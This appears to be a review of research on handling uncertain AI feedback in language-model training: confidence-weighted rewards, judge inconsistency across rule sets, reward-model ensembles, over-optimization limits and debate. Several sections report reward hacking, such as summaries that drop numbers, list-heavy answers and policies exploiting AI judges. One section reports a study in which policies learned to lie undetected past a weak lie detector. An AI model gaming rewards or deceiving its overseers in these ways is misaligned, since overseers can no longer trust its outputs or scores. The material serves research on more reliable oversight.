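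The plan dataset and CW-PO support different conclusions about doubtful pairs, mainly because their raters' doubtful verdicts differ in accuracy. PaLM 2-L's verdicts at 70% confidence still pointed towards the answer that the final judge would prefer. The doubtful verdicts of CW-PO's small rater were probably close to chance, since its verdicts overall were right less than 70% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the doubtful verdicts are before choosing between weighting and a cutoff.

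### A model that grades itself

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, used confidence in a system with no outside rater at all. A single model writes questions, checks that they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. Their method, COSE, multiplies each update in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by a weight. For an answer, the weight is

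$$w = \max(0.1,\; v \times c_V \times c_J)$$

where v is the checker's score for the quality of the question, c_V is its confidence in that score, and c_J is the judge's confidence in its verdict on the answer. The floor of 0.1 keeps doubtful cases in training.

| Average score | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 46.6 | 53.6 | 44.1 |
| COSE without weights | 80.7 | 69.3 | 45.1 |
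| COSE with weights | 85.4 | 79.6 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 55.3 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| COSE without weights | 81.0 | 68.9 | 50.4 |
| COSE with weights | 86.3 | 81.4 | 54.5 |

Removing the confidence weights lowered scores by 3 to 5 points in general reasoning and code and by 10 to 12 in mathematics. But the small Qwen model still gained 34 of its 39 points in general reasoning without them. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model went from 30 to 82.67, while a Qwen2.5 model five times its size stayed at 34.67 under the same method. Confidence weighting can't plausibly explain that jump. Another language model, gpt-4.1-nano, graded the answers, and a policy trained to satisfy one AI judge may have learned to write answers that another will accept.

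The ablation doesn't isolate confidence either, because removing the weight also removes the question-quality score v. The way Wei and colleagues calculate confidence makes this a serious problem. For each token that the judge writes, they take

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log |V|}$$

where H is the entropy of the judge's next-token distribution (a measure of how spread out it is) and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They then average over the whole output. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the judge is exactly torn between "correct" and "incorrect". Then H is 0.69, log |V| is 11.9, and the confidence is 0.94. Averaging in the more predictable tokens around the verdict brings it closer to 1.

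By this formula, a confidence of 0.31, which the paper uses in an illustration, would require the judge to spread its probability evenly over about 3,700 tokens at an average step. Real confidences probably vary much less, so most of the variation in the weights may come from v. Consistent with this, four other confidence formulas gave general reasoning scores within 0.6 points of this one. COSE is therefore decent evidence for training less on poor questions, but weak evidence for training less on doubtful verdicts.

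### Doubt about one criterion at a time

Many AI raters now work from a rubric, a list of criteria that they mark as passed or failed. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems usually give each criterion the same weight, even though a length limit is much easier to check than an empathetic tone. In the paper's example, someone nervous about an interview gets one warm, practical answer and one curt answer. The rater wrongly credits the curt answer with empathy, and that answer wins by four criteria to three.

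The rater judges each criterion in six wordings with the same meaning, at a sampling temperature of zero, so that disagreement among its answers can reveal doubtful verdicts. The majority verdict is used, but it gets less weight when the answers disagree more. The weight comes from a comparison with about 2,000 reference verdicts for which the correct answers are known. Each reference verdict's error is the distance between its share of "pass" votes and the correct answer, which is 0 for a unanimous correct verdict and 1 for a unanimous wrong one. A new verdict's weight is roughly the share of reference verdicts whose error is at least as large as the new verdict's error would be if its majority were right.

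A unanimous verdict always gets the full weight of 1. Suppose one reference verdict in five was off by at least a sixth. A single dissenting vote, which makes the split five to one, then cuts a new verdict's weight from 1 to about 0.2. The method guarantees that correct verdicts rarely get very low weights, but it doesn't prevent wrong verdicts from getting high weights. If the rater makes the same error in all six wordings, the wrong verdict keeps its full weight.

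Pan and colleagues report that their method consistently picked the preferred answer more often than equal weighting did, and that it improved policies trained with GRPO. Simpler measures of doubt gave mixed results. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the rater, weighting by votes across repeated random samples raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on a hard part of RewardBench 2, but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on RM-Bench.

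The weights for each answer add up to 1, so the method moves influence between criteria without reducing the total. If the rater is equally unsure about every criterion, the final score is the same as if it were equally sure about all of them. To make such an answer train the policy less, a developer needs a second weight.

### When the rules cause the doubt

Testing six wordings of one criterion cannot detect doubt that depends on which other rules the rater is reading. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied this in November in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They used six AI judges and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Each judge read 500 conversations, once with all the rules together and once with each rule alone.

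Judges were more lenient when they read a rule as part of the larger set than when they read it alone. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed by a statistically significant amount, almost always toward leniency. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the reply called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it read only the rule against giving regulated advice, but no violation of any rule when it read all 57.

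The largest shifts were often on style, such as being concise, but the judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI ranks at the highest level, including one about preventing imminent harm. It isn't always clear which reading is right. Liao and colleagues also describe a reply that urged a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. That reply breaks the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour if the rule is read alone, but it is at least arguable when the rule is read alongside one about preventing harm.

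The researchers call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the verdict implied by its separate checks of each rule, where one violation counts as a violation of the set. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57. Some of that increase would occur even without leniency. If each separate check raised a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others, 57 checks would raise at least one in 68% of conversations. The comparison of individual rules is stronger evidence of leniency because it doesn't depend on combining many checks.

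A judge can give one verdict when it sees a rule alone and a different one when it sees the rule within the full set, and be sure of both. When judges had to rule on each item in the full set before giving an overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the items. So asking a judge to check that its overall verdict follows from its item verdicts won't expose the problem. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly won't either, if the judge answers consistently under each prompt. A developer has to change the context, for example by comparing verdicts on a rule alone and within the set, and treat a change in verdict as a sign of doubt.

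Liao and colleagues cite published methods, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that typically judge each rule separately and combine the verdicts into a reward. Policies trained this way may face a stricter overseer than one given the full document. The study tested only judges, so how much this changes a trained policy is unknown.

Some of this doubt can be removed before training. Requiring judges to go through the rules one by one helped three of the six judges and made two worse. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped. Two revised sets, both with explicit priorities and exemptions, made about a fifth of conversations consistent and 4% newly inconsistent. When two rules conflict, resolving the conflict in the rules themselves seems better than giving every affected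 verdict a low weight.

### Moving trust to another signal

A developer who has other feedback to use need not train less on a case with a doubtful label. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AdaptEvo*, on content moderation at the social media company Xiaohongshu. Each of 3,395 training cases had labels from four people, one of whom set the reference label. The researchers multiplied a measure of agreement among the four by a score for how well the written rules and evidence supported the reference label. An AI model, Kimi-K3, judged that support, and the score was 1 for supported, 0.6 for ambiguous and 0.2 for unsupported.

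The two measures often differed. Kimi-K3 rated 26.7% of the unanimous cases as ambiguous or unsupported, and 43% of the disputed ones as supported. Raters can therefore agree on cases that the rules don't clearly settle, though Kimi-K3's assessments may be wrong.

With the combined confidence C, the reward for an answer (before small penalties for misusing tools) is

$$R = 0.9\,C \times R_{\text{label}} + (1 - 0.9\,C) \times R_{\text{process}}$$

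R_label measures agreement with the reference label, and R_process is an AI judge's score for how well the policy gathered evidence and applied the rules. The label counts for 90% of the reward if all four people agree and the rules support them, and about 32% if one person dissents and the rules are ambiguous. This design suits GRPO because GRPO would cancel a weight applied to the whole reward. Changing the mixture can still change which answers score higher, provided the process scores differ between answers.

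| Reward (label : process) | Exact label, same period | Pass or violation, same period | Exact label, later rules | Pass or violation, later rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9% | 66.1% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Label only | 54.4% | 68.5% | 51.9% | 65.2% |
| Label only, surest cases | 53.3% | 68.8% | 52.9% | 65.5% |
| Fixed 80:20 | 54.3% | 67.6% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| Fixed 50:50 | 54.2% | 67.9% | 54.0% | 66.2% |
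| Fixed 20:80 | 55.6% | 67.3% | 54.8% | 65.8% |
| Set by confidence | 55.4% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 67.3% |

The fairest comparison is with a fixed mixture that gives the label the same average share as the confidence-based method does. The paper's case counts imply that this average is 68%, which falls between the fixed 80:20 and 50:50 mixtures. Setting the share by confidence beat the better of those two by about 1 point on exact labels in both periods, by 0.2 points on pass-or-violation decisions in the same period, and by 1.1 points on those decisions under later rules. The gains are small and come from single runs, but this comparison isolates the effect of confidence better than COSE's ablation does.

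The full system gained 7.5 points over label-only training, but only 1 point came from the confidence-based reward. Written guidance, which a stronger model had distilled from earlier mistakes, added 3.7 points, and further training with a revised rubric added 2.8.

Abstention also looks better if training stops early. The policy trained only on the surest cases reached 55.1% on exact labels under later rules after 10 steps, but its score then fell to 52.9%. The confidence-based policy scored 55.2% after 60 steps. Picking the abstaining policy's best checkpoint after seeing the test results overstates its performance, but part of the advantage of the confidence-based reward is that accuracy held up over a longer run.

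Relying more on process feedback helps only if that feedback is sound. In two other runs by Wan and colleagues, the process score rose to nearly its maximum while agreement with the reference labels fell, in one case from 0.57 to 0.46. The support ratings could also be biased. Kimi-K3 checked a violation label against one specific rule but a "pass" label against every rule that might apply. If it becomes more lenient when it reads many rules together, as the judges in Liao and colleagues' study did, it will rate too many "pass" labels as well supported, and the policy will train hardest on some violations that were wrongly labeled "pass".

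## Does a reward model's uncertainty protect against over-training?

In two of the content-moderation runs, the process score rose almost to its maximum while agreement with the reference labels fell. This is *over-optimization*, where training keeps raising the overseer's score after the quality the score is meant to measure has started to drop. If developers knew how uncertain a reward model was about each answer, they could lower the scores that were most uncertain and perhaps prevent the drop.

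### How training goes too far

Measuring over-optimization with people would be expensive, because they would have to regrade the policy's answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90% of those labels. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

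The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers found this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

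The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

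Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. DPO also suffers from over-optimization, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

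Every label in Gao and colleagues' experiment agreed with the gold model, so wrong labels can't explain the decline. Random noise in the proxy's scores can't easily explain it either. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each point of proxy score brings an average true gain of

$$\frac{\text{Var(true reward)}}{\text{Var(true reward)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

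This is the Kalman gain again. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind makes progress look larger than it is but doesn't reverse it. Since the gold score fell, the proxies must also have made other errors, probably on the unusual answers that training had moved the policy towards. Weighting the original labels by confidence does little about those answers, because nobody labelled them.

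### Three ways to combine several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same job, usually on the same data but with different random seeds. The seed changes the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The models' scores tend to be similar for answers like those in the training data and to differ more for unfamiliar ones, but the differences can be large even on simple questions. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and the models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely.

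*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble's members into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple c of the variance. Suppose eight of ten members score answer A at 1.0 and the other two score it at −1.0, while all ten score answer B at 0.5.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
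|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.28 | 0.50 | B |

One member with a large enough error can still give A the highest mean score, so the mean isn't pessimistic. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate A, but it makes each answer's score depend entirely on the member that rates it lowest.

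Taking the minimum also requires all members to score on the same scale. Bradley–Terry training fits only the differences between rewards, so a member can score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do and fit the data equally well. The minimum would then always come from that member, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

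Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and ensembles of five proxies. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling and clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75%. Using the mean led to over-optimization in that setting, but using either of the two pessimistic rules did not.

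Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the final policy was clearly worse. Subtracting the variance seems to have kept policies away from answers on which the members disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% when the researchers subtracted a tenth of the variance.

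### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed in June that the three rules are cases of one formula. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may shift that distribution towards low values but pays a cost for doing so, measured by KL divergence and multiplied by β. The worst result that the adversary can bring about is

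$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free and it gives the minimum. If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gives exactly

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance rule with c set to 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β as the coefficient of the KL penalty (λ in the earlier formulas), so the penalty also determines the size of the deduction.

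When β = 0.25, the deduction is twice the variance. An answer with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 falls to 1.0 − 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. An answer with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1 falls only to 0.7 − 2 × 0.1² = 0.68, so it now ranks higher. If the starting policy was equally likely to write either answer, then without the deduction the best policy writes the uncertain answer 3.3 times as often as the safer one. With the deduction, it writes the safer answer about twice as often as the uncertain one.

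The Gaussian shortcut can go badly wrong when the members split into camps. For answer A in the table above, with eight scores of 1.0 and two of −1.0, the results are:

| β | Full formula | Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1 the shortcut gives −2.60, although no member scored the answer below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because it is hard to tell the shape of the distribution from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five members. In the worked example, if everything else were known exactly, a variance estimate from five members would be low enough to put the uncertain answer back in first place about 37% of the time.

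Tying the deduction to the KL penalty also makes the deduction very large when the penalty is weak. At Coste and colleagues' coefficient of 0.01, the formula sets c to 50, compared with the 0.1 they used in the run that limited the growth in variance. An answer with a spread of 0.5 would then lose 12.5 points. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal, and that they tied them for simplicity. Their argument is theoretical, so 1/(2β) is at most a starting point for tuning.

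### Why doubt could also raise a reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula in which uncertainty *raises* the reward, to μ + σ²/(2β) in the Gaussian case. This formula treats training as Bayesian inference about which answers are optimal, where an answer's chance of being optimal is proportional to e^(r/β). The exponential rises more steeply above the mean than it falls below it, so averaging over the possible rewards favours uncertain answers. In the worked example, the uncertain answer's reward rises to 1.5 and the safer one's to 0.72, and the best policy produces the uncertain answer about 23 times as often.

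The sign of the adjustment for uncertainty depends on whether the developer trusts the distribution. The Bayesian version treats the distribution as correct, so the true reward is as likely to be above the mean as below it. The pessimistic version assumes that the distribution may be wrong in the most harmful direction. A developer who trusted the distribution and wanted only the highest expected reward would use the mean and ignore the spread, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a deduction.

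Pessimism is justified because training searches for high scores. If 100 answers are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 1.25 too high on average. Errors that average to zero over all answers are positive on average among the answers that training favours, and this bias is largest where the scores are least certain. There is less need for pessimism to correct this bias when a strong KL penalty limits the search.

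### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion than Coste and colleagues. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each ranked 16 answers, their top-ranked answers differed more than half the time.

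Reward models that shared a pretraining run also shared many mistakes, so ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons. An ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining won 90%. All three figures may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. When the researchers used PaLM 2 to judge policies trained with reinforcement learning, they saw more reward hacking.

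The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the minimum did worse. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging out individual members' errors, and lowering the reward when members disagreed added little. The more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only on summaries scored by the smaller reward models.

No rule helped when all members made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. The ensembles did not detect these changes because every member scored such answers highly.

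Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's spread is informative near the boundary between good and bad answers but can be too small far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Over-optimization moves the policy into that region. When the members agree on a score there, the deduction σ²/(2β) is close to zero, no matter how inflated μ is.

### Newer measures of uncertainty

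Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward. They measured an answer's uncertainty by how much its reward distribution overlapped with those of other answers, and subtracted ten times that overlap from the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each method and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's.

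| Reward | Steps before decline | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic reward model | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 40%, but their best policies were about as good as the single model's. The plain mean delayed it as long as the two pessimistic rules did, which again suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging. A developer who can test a policy often and stop at its peak would therefore have gained little from these ensembles. They would be more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

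The probabilistic model also reached a higher peak. Sun and colleagues tried several penalty weights for their method but kept the original setting for the variance rule, so the comparison may favour their method. At a weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Overlap is also an odd measure to use against inflated scores, because an answer that scores far above all the others overlaps little with them. It is treated as fairly certain and gets a smaller penalty than an average answer. For example, if all answers have a standard deviation of 1, two with the same mean overlap completely, while two with means 4 points apart have an overlap of 0.14.

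Banerjee and colleagues put the uncertainty into the KL penalty instead. They multiply the penalty for making an answer more likely by the variance of its score, so the policy can shift more easily towards answers with reliable scores. In a toy problem with three possible answers, the worst answer had the least reliable score. Ordinary training had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, and the weighted penalty cut this to 0.15%.

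They also trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language model and reward model. With the weighted penalty, the policies' true rewards varied less from run to run, though this may be partly because the policies changed less during training. In part of the experiment, an AI judge gave each answer a range of scores between 1 and 100. A range from 40 to 60 has a variance of 33, so unless the developer rescales the scores, the penalty for that answer is 33 times the usual one. The theory also assumes that errors are centred on the truth and independent between answers, which does not hold for the shared preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

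### Limiting the whole run

When the members of an ensemble share an error, a limit on total training still helps, because it doesn't depend on knowing which scores are wrong. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. Such a limit doesn't raise the gold score at a given distance, so its value depends on choosing the right place to stop.

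Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connected that choice to the overseer's reliability. They take answers from the starting policy and measure the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward. They say that reward hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it started with. Their theorem gives a minimum for the true gain, with both gains in standard deviations of the respective reward under the starting policy:

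$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² divergence also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of how many times likelier each answer has become, minus 1. If the average is five times, χ² is 4. If the proxy score has risen by 1.5 standard deviations when χ² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.70 standard deviations with r = 0.9, but could have fallen by as much as 0.46 with r = 0.5.

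Maximising the right-hand side means training on the proxy reward minus a penalty on √χ². The penalty's strength is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so training should be limited more tightly when the overseer is less reliable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead trained the policy to maximise the worst-case true reward compatible with r. Their penalty is slightly different, and its strength, √(1 − r²)/r, grows without limit as the proxy becomes useless.

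| Correlation r | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.18 |

Improving the overseer helps mainly when the overseer is already good. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' rule, raising r from 0.3 to 0.7 loosens the limit by only a quarter, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 loosens it by two thirds.

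Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties on a chatbot and in simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the policy's cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left everyone on the ramps stuck. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (in thousands for traffic and glucose), and higher is better.

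| Penalty | Chatbot | Traffic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL, on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| χ², on actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| χ², on situations and actions | same as above | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| *Starting policy* | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |

For the chatbot, having a limit mattered far more than the kind of limit. The χ² penalty has an advantage in principle because it grows much faster for unusual answers. When an answer goes from 10 times to 1,000 times as likely as before, its contribution to the KL penalty triples, while its contribution to the χ² penalty grows a hundredfold.

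The simulations show that comparing only an agent's actions can miss the harm they cause. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in behaviour, but over time it takes the patient far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the policy reaches detects this. Such a penalty would matter more for language models that carry out long tasks than for those that give single answers.

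The researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. Liu and colleagues instead chose r using their own worst-case measure, but they say there is no principled way to choose it. A developer could have experts regrade a sample of the starting policy's answers and estimate r from the results. With 200 answers and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.05. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of answers in the sample.

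Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble on the chatbot task. The ensemble improved only slightly on the starting policy's true reward and did worse than their method in the worst case, though their method trains for that measure. They suggest using both, with an ensemble supplying a better proxy and the penalty limiting how far training goes. Coste and colleagues got their best reinforcement learning results by combining an ensemble with a KL penalty.

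The right limit also depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in September that in a simplified model, the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise the ceiling and only adds risk. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by just 37%.

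To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well. The pattern held when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, while some of Coste and colleagues' runs passed a KL divergence of 150. The result is a guide to how the KL budget should grow with data, but its size doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

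A limit on training can also affect whether a model becomes honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label training data in a setting where raters preferred undetected lies. With an accurate detector, reinforcement learning generally produced honest policies. With a weaker detector, the policy stayed honest under a strong KL penalty but learned to deceive without being caught under a weak one. The strong penalty worked because it kept the policy close to a starting model that was already mostly honest. It would not have made a dishonest starting model honest.

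## Should debaters be rewarded by how sure the judge is?

A limit on training contains the damage from an overseer's errors but doesn't correct them. Debate is meant to help the overseer notice them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In a common recent version, one player proposes an answer, another (the critic) attacks it, and a weaker AI model judges the exchange. The verdict sets both players' rewards, and whatever one player gains, the other loses.

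The developer still has to decide whether the reward should depend only on who won or also on how sure the judge was.

### Paying for a win or by probability

Suppose the developer runs the judge eight times and six of the votes go to the proposer. A reward for winning gives the proposer 1 and the critic 0, while a reward based on the judge's probability gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

The two schemes can give the proposer the same expected reward. If q is the probability that a single run favours the proposer, the expected reward is q whether one run decides the winner or the reward is the average of eight votes. Averaging only reduces the noise. At q = 0.75, it cuts the standard deviation of the reward from 0.43 to 0.15. The incentives differ when the developer applies a cutoff, either by giving the win to the player with the most votes or by reading the judge's probability directly and giving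 the win to whichever player has more than 50%. The table shows the proposer's expected reward, with tied votes split equally.

| Judge's probability for the proposer | Win if above 50% | Win by majority of eight votes | Average of eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With a cutoff on the probability, a proposer who has raised the judge's probability to 55% has already won and gains nothing by raising it further. If the reward is the probability itself, raising it to 95% earns the proposer another 0.40. This is useful if the proposer raises it by supplying more evidence. But if the evidence justifies only 55%, the proposer is rewarded for making the judge overconfident. The critic loses the same 0.40, so it has an equally strong incentive to bring the probability back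 down. This protects the judge only if sound objections sway it at least as much as empty persuasion does.

Rewarding debaters by the judge's probability has an advantage when one side usually loses. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that right answers get 25% of the votes and wrong answers get 10%. Under majority voting, a right answer earns the proposer only 0.07 more reward than a wrong one. Averaging the votes raises that difference to 0.15, which gives the proposer a stronger reason to get the answer right.

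Rewarding debaters by the judge's confidence can also favor honesty where a cutoff would not. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. Both agents would pass a 50% cutoff, so the cutoff would reward them equally. They propose to measure oversight methods by the difference between the two agents' scores, which here is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, debate gave truthful agents a larger advantage than any method in which the judge heard only one side. The researchers told the agents which answer to defend and didn't train them, so the test measured the incentive to be honest but not whether agents would learn to be honest.

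### How often sure judges are right

Rewarding debaters according to the probability a judge assigns to their answer makes sense only if judges tend to be right when they are sure. Much of the evidence comes from questions about short stories that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they choose. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

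*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 54%. The human judges' confidence ratings were well calibrated, more so for debate than for consultancy. When the researchers discarded the less confident verdicts, debate remained more accurate than consultancy at every cutoff they tried. In an earlier study with human debaters, Michael and colleagues (2023) also found that judges did better with debate. Those judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

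Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident as a judge when they asked it for a probability. It also agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts from the two earlier studies, along with the human judges' verdicts and confidence ratings. Roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. The trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated. The most reliable measure of its confidence was the probability it gave to each debater's name, rather than the percentage it wrote out.

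In these studies, debaters could quote the story, and Khan and colleagues' judges knew which quotations a program had verified. A decisive quotation could give a judge good reason to be sure. Confidence may be less trustworthy when the judge has to weigh unfamiliar claims without such evidence.

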